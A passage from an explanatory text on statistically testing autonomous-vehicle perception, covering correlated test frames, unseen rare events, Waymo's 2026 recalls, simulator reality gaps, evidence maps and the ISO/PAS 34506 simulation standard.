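If the frames were independent, the variance would be mσ², so the bracketed term is the factor by which correlation increases it. Dividing the number of frames by this factor, the design effect, gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative. For clips of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.9 = 270.1, so 30,000 frames are as informative as 30,000 / 270.1, or about 111, independent frames.

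| Correlation within a clip | Design effect | Independent frames that 30,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.99 | 7,519 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 971 |
| 0.5 | 150.5 | 199 |
| 0.9 | 270.1 | 111 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 |

If all 30,000 frames pass, a tester who ignores the correlation will claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But the frames are equivalent to only 111 independent ones, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.7%, or 1 in 37. Even a correlation of 0.01, which is easy to overlook, removes three quarters of the evidence, because a clip has so many pairs of frames.

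If the system makes no errors in the test, the tester can't estimate r, because the results don't vary. A cautious tester assumes that r is 1 and counts clips instead of frames. Labelling one frame per clip is then enough. This cuts the labelling by a factor of 300 and, at a correlation of 0.9, reduces the evidence only from 111 independent frames to 100. To reach 29,956 independent frames, the tester needs that many separate clips, ideally from different days, streets and cars, because two clips from the same rainy evening are also alike.

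### Kinds of input that have not turned up yet

A random sample can also help testers estimate how much they have not yet seen. Driving has a *long tail*, meaning many kinds of event that are each very rare but together fairly common. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles, a car will meet one about every 1,000 miles. After a million miles of recording, about 90% of the kinds will still be missing from the data, and the car will still meet a new kind about every 1,100 miles.

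Nobody knows the true list of kinds, but the *Good–Turing estimate* avoids the need for one. Alan Turing devised it, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If n inputs include N₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

This works because any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have been new exactly when no other input was of the same kind. That is true of N₁ of the n inputs. If kind k has probability p_k, the expected value of N₁/n is the sum over all kinds of p_k(1 − p_k)^(n−1), which is also the chance that the last input is of a kind not seen in the n − 1 inputs before it. So the estimate is right on average for a sample of n − 1 inputs, whatever the probabilities are.

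Suppose a tester logs 200 encounters with objects lying or moving in the lane:

| Kind of object | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 90 |
| Cardboard box | 50 |
| Piece of tyre | 30 |
| Branch | 15 |
| Dog | 7 |
| Mattress | 2 |
| Ladder, sofa, kayak, goose, ironing board, wheelbarrow | 1 each |

Six kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next object is of a new kind is about 6/200, or 3%. The estimate is rough, because six could easily have been three or ten. It also depends on how the tester groups objects into kinds. If the sofa and the mattresses all count as furniture, only five kinds appeared once and the estimate drops to 2.5%. The estimate also requires counting encounters rather than frames. The kayak fills hundreds of frames of video, so a program counting frames would find no kind that appeared once and would put the chance of a new kind at zero.

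The 3% estimate helps in deciding when to stop collecting. If another 200 encounters lower it only to 2.5%, the tail is long, and more driving on the same roads will be a slow way to find the rare objects in it. The estimate can't be used to predict what the next new object will be or whether the car will handle it.

### Recording in one place and driving in another

All these calculations apply to the inputs from which the sample came. If the car goes into service somewhere else, the overall failure rate changes even when the detector doesn't, because it is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs:

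failure rate = Σ (share of inputs in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

Suppose a detector fails on 1 in 100,000 images without rain and 1 in 1,000 images with rain. In a desert city where 2% of images show rain, it fails on about 1 in 33,600 images. In a city where 20% show rain, it fails on about 1 in 4,800, or roughly seven times as often. A team that tested only in the desert city could correctly find that the detector meets the target of 1 in 10,000 there, even though its failure rate in the second city is about twice the target.

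The same formula can be used to correct the average. If the tester knows the failure rate in rain and how often it rains in the new city, new weights give the new average. But the desert recordings contain few rainy images, so they give a poor estimate of the failure rate in rain, and reweighting can't help with conditions they lack altogether. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Those miles provide plenty of evidence about driving in San Francisco but very little about driving on snowy streets.

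Changing how a system is used has the same effect as changing the city. Waymo took its cars onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars' earlier miles on city streets, however many, could not include a closed freeway lane.

### Labels, danger and new software

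Every image in the sample needs a correct label. At a minute each, labelling 29,956 images takes a person about 500 hours. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the set contains about 30 wrong labels. A detector that fails once in 10,000 inputs will make about three real mistakes on this set, but it will also appear to make about 30 others because the labels are wrong. Checking every disagreement between detector and label removes these false errors, but it can't find images that both got wrong in the same way, such as one with a dark figure that neither the labeller nor the network noticed.

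Tests of a whole car can use collisions as the oracle, which nobody needs to label. Like the crash oracle for ordinary software, this oracle misses other kinds of failure, so a car that drives through a building site without hitting anyone passes the test.

Dangerous cases are hard to collect by any method. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, testing on the road exposes other people to the failures it is meant to reveal. Recordings of careful human drivers contain few near-collisions. If a safety driver takes the wheel, the recording no longer shows what the car would have done. Staging the scene on a closed track with a dummy is safer, but the result is no longer a random sample of real-world driving. If recordings of rare dangerous cases exist, testers can deliberately draw them more often and correct for this with weights, a method called importance sampling.

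New software weakens the evidence a tester has already gathered. Strictly, 29,956 tests without a failure are evidence only about the network that was tested. Running an updated network on the same images is easy, but the images are no longer a fair sample for the new version if engineers used them to find and fix mistakes, because the engineers kept the changes that made the network pass on those images. Miles driven on the road cannot be replayed. Waymo's latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and even if each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would need about ten months to repeat 275 million miles for a single version.

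An update can also improve a system in some situations and make it worse in others. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), an opinion column on Waymo's recalls, describes research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and a team at the University of Michigan. They found that training for safety in some driving scenarios could make a system less safe in others, which they called a seesaw effect.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

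Waymo's 2026 recalls show the kinds of problems that a very large sample of real driving can reveal. Most of the evidence comes from reports the company had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, so the explanations of what went wrong are Waymo's own.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a single event. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the car away and that no one was injured. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

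The car had noticed the water, so this was mainly a fault in *planning*, the part of the system that chooses speed and path. A tester who checked only whether the perception network found the water in thousands of flood photographs might have found nothing wrong. Perception may still have contributed, because the car registered the water only as *potentially* impassable, and flat brown water looks much the same whether it is ankle-deep or waist-deep.

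Waymo first responded by shrinking the operational design domain. On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In a statement carried by Traffic Technology Today, the company called the matter an area of improvement and said it was working on further software safeguards.

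### Closed freeway lanes

The June recall involved 3,871 vehicles and at least 13 events, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs, which makes these six events perception faults. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. With the second cause, a car might detect the cones and still choose the closed lane because it treated a nearby lorry as the greater danger. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of these seven events were perception faults.

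All 13 events happened on three dates. One closure can cause an event for every robotaxi that passes, since they run the same software. The events are therefore correlated, like frames of a video, and amount to far fewer than 13 independent observations.

Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes, but the changes did not prevent the events in May. The committee met about those the next day. The public learned of the problem when a Bay Area passenger posted a video of a ride through a construction zone. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its freeway service the same week. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as saying that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and told regulators without being asked.

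Waymo addressed both causes by changing the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. A new filing lists at least eight events between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Waymo issued another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. California barred the company from its freeways two days later. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and it still had no final remedy at the end of November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls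 On The Same Day*). The new filing again mentions both poor recognition of closed lanes and failure to avoid them.

The June update may have helped without being enough. Judging that requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly as well as how many they entered. By the rule of three, showing that an updated car enters fewer than 1 closed lane in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent closures without an error, and the cars can hardly have encountered that many in the three days after the November update. School buses present a similar problem. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because cars that had stopped for a bus were driving off too early. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, since most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic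 Control* (2026).

### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in refining its technology, and says that its cars make roads safer. It has considerable evidence for the safety claim. By its count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over the 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Those figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For serious crashes, the company puts the reduction at 95%.

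The human figure is an estimate of what drivers would have done on the same roads, so the result depends on how the company makes the comparison, which is why Loupia advises caution. But an independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for people. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter either way, which is much too precise for chance to explain a threefold difference. CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to this average.

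A system can have a good average despite a serious fault in a condition that makes up a small part of all driving, such as closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn events, so they add nothing to its crash rate. California's regulator still judged the events an imminent hazard because people were working in the closed lanes.

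## Building test inputs in a simulator and checking them against reality

Watching an updated robotaxi approach 3,000 closed freeway lanes could take years on real roads. A *simulator*, a program that computes a virtual world and what a sensor would record there, can produce all 3,000 from one template, each with different cones, traffic and light. The rule of three does not apply to these tests, because the closures come from the tester's template and not from the roads the car will use. The tester must also check whether a car that avoids virtual cones would avoid real ones.

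### From a scene description to a camera frame

Suppose the pedestrian detector runs in a simulated car that is approaching a person at night. The simulator repeats the same steps many times per simulated second:

1. It loads a description of the scene. Foretellix's *Making Sense of the Standards in AV*, a software vendor's guide, explains that files in the OpenDRIVE format describe lanes, junctions and slopes, while OpenSCENARIO describes the other road users and their behaviour.
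2. It moves the other road users. They may follow a script ("step out when the car is 20 metres away"), obey rules such as keeping a two-second gap, or copy patterns that a model has learned from recorded traffic.
3. It renders the picture. For each pixel, the program works out which surface lies in that direction and how much light the surface reflects towards the camera.
4. It applies a *sensor model*, which turns this ideal picture into what a particular camera would record, with its lens distortion, exposure, blur and noise.
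5. It passes the frame to the system under test, which decides whether to brake. A model of the vehicle then computes where the car will be a moment later, and the cycle starts again.

The last step makes the test a *closed loop*, in which the car's decisions change what it sees next. A recording can't do this.

A tester can overlook the sensor model because images look better without one. Light arrives in separate photons, so if a pixel collects n photons on average, the count varies by about √n from frame to frame. A sunlit coat might send 10,000 photons to a pixel, which gives 1% noise, while a dark coat on an unlit road might send 25, which gives 20%. If the simulator leaves out this noise, the dark coat will appear as a clean shape, and the detector may find it more easily than it would in reality.

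### A lidar in fog

A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. If the echo takes t seconds and light travels at speed c, the surface is at a distance R = ct/2. A simulator can compute these distances from geometry alone, but a real lidar registers a point only if the echo is strong enough. For a surface larger than the beam, the strength is roughly

P ∝ ρ × cos θ × e^(−2αR) / R²

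Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, θ is the angle at which the beam strikes it, and α measures how quickly the air absorbs or scatters light. The 2 accounts for the light travelling out and back.

Suppose a lidar can only just detect a person in a dark coat at 100 metres in clear air. At 50 metres, the echo is four times as strong as it needs to be. In fog so thick that only 5% of the light survives 100 metres of travel, the round trip to a person 50 metres away reduces the echo to a fifth of the minimum, and the person disappears from the data. A simulator that draws fog in the camera image but leaves this exponential loss of light out of the lidar model would still show the person clearly in the lidar data.

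Researchers fit such models to measurements. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, 14 used models of lidar physics to narrow the difference between simulation and reality. These models covered effects such as weakening of the signal by weather, reflectance and lost points. Three studies used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray to make comparisons with a real sensor under controlled conditions.

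### Free labels, safe accidents and single changes

A simulator can label its images as it draws them because it places each pedestrian and can list exactly which pixels the pedestrian covers. But if a van hides everything except one shoe, the simulator will still record a pedestrian, even though no person could confidently label the image. The tester therefore has to decide how much of a pedestrian must be visible before a missed detection counts as a failure.

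Simulated accidents hurt nobody, and a tester can repeat them after every software update, unlike miles on the road.

Perhaps the most useful advantage of a simulator is that the tester can change one condition and keep everything else the same. If a detector finds a person in a light coat but misses the same person, in the same posture on the same street, when the coat is dark, the coat must have caused the miss. Two recordings of different people in different coats can't show this, because they also differ in posture, background and light. Testers can use the same control to build every case in a covering array, or let a search program adjust the settings to look for failures.

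A simulator can't supply the frequencies, however. The tester chooses how often it rains.

### Hand-built worlds and reconstructed streets

Artists and programmers traditionally build a simulator's streets from a library of roads, houses, trees and cars. The tester can put anything anywhere and view the scene from any angle, in any weather. But the same few trees and cars recur, surfaces are too clean, and the result resembles a video game. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator of this kind, is the most popular in the research Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed, appearing in 45 studies.

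A newer approach reconstructs a street from a recording. One widely used method, *Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. A training program adjusts each blob's position, shape, colour and opacity until pictures drawn from the blobs match the recorded frames. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and adds up their colours:

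pixel colour = Σ cᵢ aᵢ (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The factors in brackets give the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. Once trained, the blobs can also be drawn from positions near the recorded path. Further away, the picture falls apart, because no camera ever saw the far side of the parked cars. The recorded light is also fixed in the colours, so it is hard to turn a sunny street into a wet night.

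*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The tool starts from camera frames and the camera's position for each one. It detects the parked cars, averages repeated detections of the same car, and lets a person correct the result. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap and builds a plain copy of the street in CARLA. Separately, it trains Gaussian splats on the recorded frames. During a test, CARLA simulates the car's movement, and the splats render the images the driving network receives.

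The tool's splatted pictures were much closer to the recording than CARLA's own. Their Fréchet inception distance from the recording, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is zero for identical sets, was 37.7, compared with 245.9 for CARLA's. But reconstruction makes the labels less accurate. When Jannussi and colleagues compared the CARLA copy with the recorded street, the areas covered by cars had an average overlap score of 0.577, where 1 is perfect. For two car outlines of equal size, that would mean about 73% of each lies inside the other. A tester who used the CARLA cars as labels for the splatted pictures would be scoring the detector against slightly misplaced boxes. The tool also reconstructs only parked cars, so it can't yet replay a pedestrian stepping out between them.

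Driving world models do without the explicit scene altogether.

### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues define the *reality gap* as the difference between something obtained from a simulation and its real counterpart. The gap can mislead testers in two ways. *False confidence* occurs when the system passes in simulation but would fail in reality, as the detector might with the noiseless dark coat. A *false alarm* is a failure that occurs only in simulation, so engineers look for a fault in the car when the fault is in the simulator.

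Suppose a team prepares 200 versions of a scene in which a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked van. It runs each version once in the simulator and once on a closed track:

| | Car hits the dummy on the track | Car stops in time on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Car hits the dummy in the simulator** | 12 | 18 (false alarms) |
| **Car stops in time in the simulator** | 8 (false confidence) | 162 |

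When most tests pass, the rate of agreement between simulator and track is a poor measure of how good the simulator is. Here the two agree in 174 of the 200 cases, or 87%. A simulator in which the car always stopped would be useless for finding failures, yet it would agree with the track in 180 cases, or 90%.

The simulator missed 8 of the 20 real collisions (40%), and 18 of the 30 collisions it predicted (60%) were false alarms. Which error matters more depends on how the team uses the simulator. If the team only wants a list of suspicious scenes to try on the track, the simulator is useful, because 12 of the 30 scenes it flagged produced real collisions, compared with 10% of scenes picked at random. If the team wants to skip track tests for the 170 scenes the car passed in simulation, it has to accept that the car would hit the dummy in 8 of them, or nearly 5%.

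It is much harder to show that false confidence is rare. Even if the simulator had reproduced all 20 real collisions, it could still miss up to 14% of such collisions, according to the calculation behind the rule of three. Stronger evidence would require more physical failures, which the team built the simulator to avoid.

Running each scene only once also exaggerates the gap between the simulator and reality. If the car hits the dummy half the time in both, one run in each will give different results half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. Teams therefore need to repeat scenes that are close to the line between pass and fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table, with these scenes separated from routine ones.

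### The same test in both worlds

The most direct evidence comes from running the same driving system in a simulator and on a physical car. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) did this with a small physical car and its *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. The physical car could not measure how well it was driving, so the researchers estimated its position from its camera images. They then tested both cars with unusual inputs and with images altered to mislead the network.

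The twin was faithful, but important differences in behaviour remained. The study also found that in certain configurations the outcome did carry over to reality, and in others the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what would happen in reality. A tester could skip the physical run in those cases. However, a small car on a track is much simpler than a road vehicle, so success at that scale doesn't show that simulator results would transfer to a full-sized one.

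Jannussi and colleagues used a full-sized car, a modified Volkswagen Passat, on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. A network steered from the front camera while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They ran it three times on the street, three times in plain CARLA and three times in CARLA with splatted pictures:

| | Real street | Splatted pictures | Plain CARLA |
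|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the route completed | 100% | 100% | 20 to 23% |
| Time outside the reference driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | not given |

In plain CARLA, the car left the road twice and hit another car once. All three were false alarms, since the same network drove the real street without trouble. The road layout and the parked cars were the same in both simulations, so the difference in the pictures caused the failures.

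Three runs are very few. If the pictures had made no difference, all three failures among the six simulated runs would still have occurred in the CARLA runs one time in twenty. Three successful runs on the real street are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, even if the runs are independent.

The splatted runs also differed from the real ones in ways that a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. For about two thirds of the route, the car was outside the corridor set by the real drives, by an average of half a metre. Its steering had about a quarter less jitter than on the real street. These differences hardly matter on a wide, quiet road, but half a metre could change the result of a test with a cyclist beside the car.

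Neither experiment provides much evidence about false confidence. The real car never failed on the Munich street, so a simulator had no real failures to miss.

### When two simulators disagree

Lambertenghi and colleagues cite three studies for the finding that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that these results can also differ from reality. If testers who can't afford physical runs compare two simulators instead and get different results, at least one simulator must be wrong about the scene, and both may be. Even a single simulator may give different results when a test is repeated, because small differences in timing between its parts can change the outcome.

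Some researchers have tried to use the disagreement between simulators. Digital siblings combines the predictions of several simulators, and MultiSim searches for failures across them. Combining simulators helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If two simulators each miss 40% of real failures and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16%, so a tester who investigates every failure found in either one will catch 84%. But if both leave out the effect of fog on a lidar, using both won't help find the failures that fog causes. The tester also has to investigate the false alarms from both simulators.

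The test of digital siblings used a digital twin of a small car as its reference, so it could not show that digital siblings agree with a physical car. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that agreement between simulators does not imply agreement with reality.

### 235 studies, mostly about pictures

The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives the widest view of how researchers measure the reality gap. They selected 235 peer-reviewed studies from 4,195 publications, keeping those that measured the gap or tried to reduce it. Of these, 76% proposed a way to reduce it. This work is useful, but an improvement over an earlier simulator doesn't show that the remaining gap is small enough for a given test.

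Nearly all the studies, 94%, reported some check. The kind of check varied a great deal:

| What the study compared | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as image similarity or detection rates | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle movement, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measures from at least two of these four families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Only eight reported a rate of passes and failures or of *disengagements*, when the automated system hands over control or loses it. These figures don't show how many studies traced a difference between simulation and reality from the image to the test result, but few can have done so with these measures.

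Another 89 studies examined the simulator or the test rig on its own, with no driving system or perception network to test. Such a study can find that simulated lidar points resemble real ones, but it can't show whether a detector would treat them alike. Outsiders will also struggle to check the results, because 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material.

The survey left out industrial reports and anything published before 2018, so it may miss comparisons that car makers keep private. It counts publications, several of which may describe the same tool.

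### A tenth of a second and a wet bottle

A difference between simulation and reality matters to a tester only if it changes the system's behavior in a way that changes whether the test passes. Differences that people can't see may do this, so making the simulated images look more realistic can leave the test result unchanged.

Timing is one example. A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 metres to stop. If it starts braking 13 metres from a pedestrian, it stops with 0.9 metres to spare. If the car's real computer takes a tenth of a second longer than the simulated one to process the image, the car travels another 1.4 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at roughly 10 km/h. The simulated test would give false confidence even if every frame were indistinguishable from a photograph. Only two of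 the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed tried to reduce the gap by reproducing such computing delays.

Robots that handle objects depend even more on physics that a camera doesn't show. Suppose a robot arm lifts a one-kilogram bottle, which weighs 9.8 newtons, between two fingers that each press with a force of 20 newtons. Friction can support up to 2 × μ × 20 newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the bottle. With the simulator's default μ of 0.5, the grip can support 20 newtons and the robot succeeds. If the real bottle is wet and μ is 0.2, the limit is 8 newtons and the bottle slips. The network may have located the bottle and placed the fingers perfectly in both cases. Making the simulated bottle look more realistic wouldn't help a tester predict the slip, but measuring a wet bottle's friction with a force gauge would, and it would take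 only a few minutes.

Testers can avoid modelling some of this by using real parts. In a *vehicle-in-the-loop* test, a real car drives on an empty track while its computer receives virtual traffic. Sim-on-Wheels, for example, uses a real car with real sensors and controls. The brakes, tyres and delays in such a test are real, and no pedestrian is put at risk. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, 56 combined simulation with real equipment, making this the most common approach. Virtual pedestrians still have to look and move like real people, so the gap in perception remains.

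### The right output for the wrong reason

Equal outputs don't prove that a virtual copy of a photograph is good enough for testing a network, even though they seem to be a stronger test than equal pictures. A steering network might turn the wheel by the same amount for both images while following the lane markings in the photograph and the edge of the sky in the copy. Its outputs may then differ in the next scene.

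Safaei and Khastgir at the University of Warwick, with colleagues elsewhere, have developed a way to look for this. Their late-2026 work uses KITTI, a set of recordings from a car in Germany, and Virtual KITTI 2, which copies several of the drives frame by frame. Since the scene and the camera position match closely, the researchers can ask whether a network relies on the same parts of the scene in both. The network stays unchanged throughout, and the method works as follows:

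1. Give the network an image and note its output.
2. Search for a small, smooth change to the image that would shift the output by a set amount.
3. Record how much each pixel had to change. The result is a map of the evidence that decided the output.
4. Do the same for the virtual copy, average both maps over a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and take the mean squared difference between them:

D = (1/256) Σ (M_real − M_virtual)²

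D is zero if the maps are identical. From a large D, an engineer can tell that something moved but not what it was. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a second network to label each cell as one of 19 classes, such as road, building or sky, and compared the average weight of each class.

They applied this to 2,126 pairs of real and virtual images and three tasks: steering, marking the area where a car can drive, and finding lane lines. In the virtual images, the steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. The networks for the other two tasks also relied less on buildings. A developer could respond by improving the virtual buildings first.

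The steering maps may not show what determines the steering, because the searches that produced them typically missed their targets. In a sample of 50 virtual images, the search for a small change was meant to shift the output by only 0.1, but it typically ended 0.40 away from its target. The searches for the other two tasks ended much closer to their targets.

A larger analysis, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It used ten image generators to draw counterparts to each of 96 real frames from the virtual scene's layout, which gave 2,880 comparisons across three tasks. In 426 of them (14.8%), the image ranked well for appearance and output but badly for the evidence the network used.

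That percentage compares with about 13.5% expected if the rankings were unrelated. The finding is that a good appearance and a matching output barely help predict whether the evidence matches, not that they hide an unusual number of mismatches. "Ranked well" is also relative to the other images in the study. The average agreement in steering was only about 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so most of these images would have failed an ordinary comparison of outputs.

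A generator could also do worse on image similarity but better on the network's output. One generator's images were among the least similar to the virtual frames they were meant to reproduce, with a structural similarity of 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the basic generator. But the area the network marked as drivable in those images overlapped more with the area it marked in the real photographs, at 0.58 compared with 0.38.

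### A planted patch

A measure that finds differences everywhere would be useless, so the November study included a check with a known answer. Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch in one corner. In the first copy's training images, the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. In the second copy's images, the patch was meaningless, so the network had to use the road.

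They then showed both copies 60 new frames in which the patch agreed with the original network's answer. Both copies' outputs had an agreement of 0.66 with the original's, but their maps differed. The first copy's map put 3.5 times as much weight on the patch as expected from the patch's size, and it was 2.1 times as far from the original's map as the second copy's was. So the method can detect a change that comparing outputs would miss, at least for steering. A similar check did not work for the other two tasks.

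The maps also depend on the technique used to find the decisive pixels. Two techniques ranked the drivable-area images in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the correlations for steering and lane lines were only 0.13 and 0.11. The rankings are therefore too unstable for scoring one simulator against another, but they can still give a tester a list of scenes to inspect. Producing the list takes only about one second per image and task.

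A network may drive sensibly while using the left kerb in one image and the right kerb in the other, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the simulator is bad either. Even if the maps match, the car may not be safe, because they cover single images and leave out braking, timing and everything that happens after the network's output.

### A standard for virtual test environments

Regulators have to decide what a car maker must show before simulated tests count as evidence. ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires developers to specify what each tool in a safety-critical test chain is for and show that it meets the specification. Meeting this requirement doesn't establish that the whole simulation resembles the road.

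On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a specification with criteria and procedures for assessing and qualifying a *virtual test environment*, the complete set-up in which a simulated test runs. It covers closed-loop tests and open-loop tests, in which the system's decisions don't affect later inputs. ISO (2026) circulated a draft in March whose scope gave simulations of a model or its software as examples and allowed for set-ups that include real hardware or a whole vehicle.

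According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, qualification has three levels: how the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The third is easy to neglect, but an environment that predicts braking well on dry town streets could pass on performance and still be unsuitable for a test in fog.

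*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes how one Canadian project checked performance. The researchers chose safety measures, worked out how to compare virtual results with real ones for a given operational design domain and test objective, and tried the method with physical tests at a track run by Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department, which funded the underlying research. Siddartha Khastgir, one of the researchers behind the evidence maps, led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada.

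The specification does not cover validating individual models, such as models of a sensor or the vehicle's movement, or assessing the performance of the driving system. The lidar model, for example, needs a separate check that it weakens echoes in fog. Qualifying the whole environment could miss an error in this behavior if none of the comparison tests took place in fog.

Car makers have a reason to follow the specification, because new international rules will require similar evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of their simulations, track tests and road tests. A June proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Highways News notes that ISO/PAS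 34506 can support an application under UN Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

A UN agency announced on 24 June 2026 that the rules had been adopted and would take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Regulation 185 is still going through the legal process. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

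## Generating test images with learned models

A simulator can render only what somebody has modelled or recorded. For example, an artist has to model a carnival costume before a tester can check whether a pedestrian detector recognizes someone wearing it. A generative model instead learns from photographs to generate images, which may look more natural than a simulator's. But the tester loses the exact labels that a simulator provides automatically, because nobody placed the objects in the generated images.

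### From random numbers to a picture

In a variational autoencoder, which Byun and colleagues used to measure coverage, the encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in an image's code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from random draws from those ranges. Training minimises

reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The second term is smallest when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, which gives the distribution of codes its bell shape. A tester who draws random codes from the same distribution will usually get ones close to those that occurred in training, and the decoder will turn them into plausible pictures. The pictures tend to be blurred. If a code could stand for a pen stroke in either of two places, the decoder minimizes its average squared error by drawing a faint stroke in both.

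A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, has a generator G that turns a random list z into an image, and a discriminator D that estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts D to raise the following sum, and G to lower it:

average of ln D(real image) + average of ln(1 − D(G(z)))

A discriminator easily detects blur, so the generator learns to produce sharper images than an autoencoder does. However, the training objective doesn't directly penalize the generator for leaving out some kinds of image. If a digit generator produced only convincing 1s, the discriminator could still classify many of them as real. Researchers call this failure *mode collapse*.

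A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In one common version, the training program mixes an image x with random noise ε in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

mixture = (1 − s)x + sε

The network receives the mixture and s, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. A single large step would fail because pure noise contains no information about which image to produce, so the best prediction would lead to the average of all the training images. After a few small steps, a vague shape appears, and later predictions can build on it. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind, takes these steps on a compressed version of the image and then expands the result.

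### Labels and prompts

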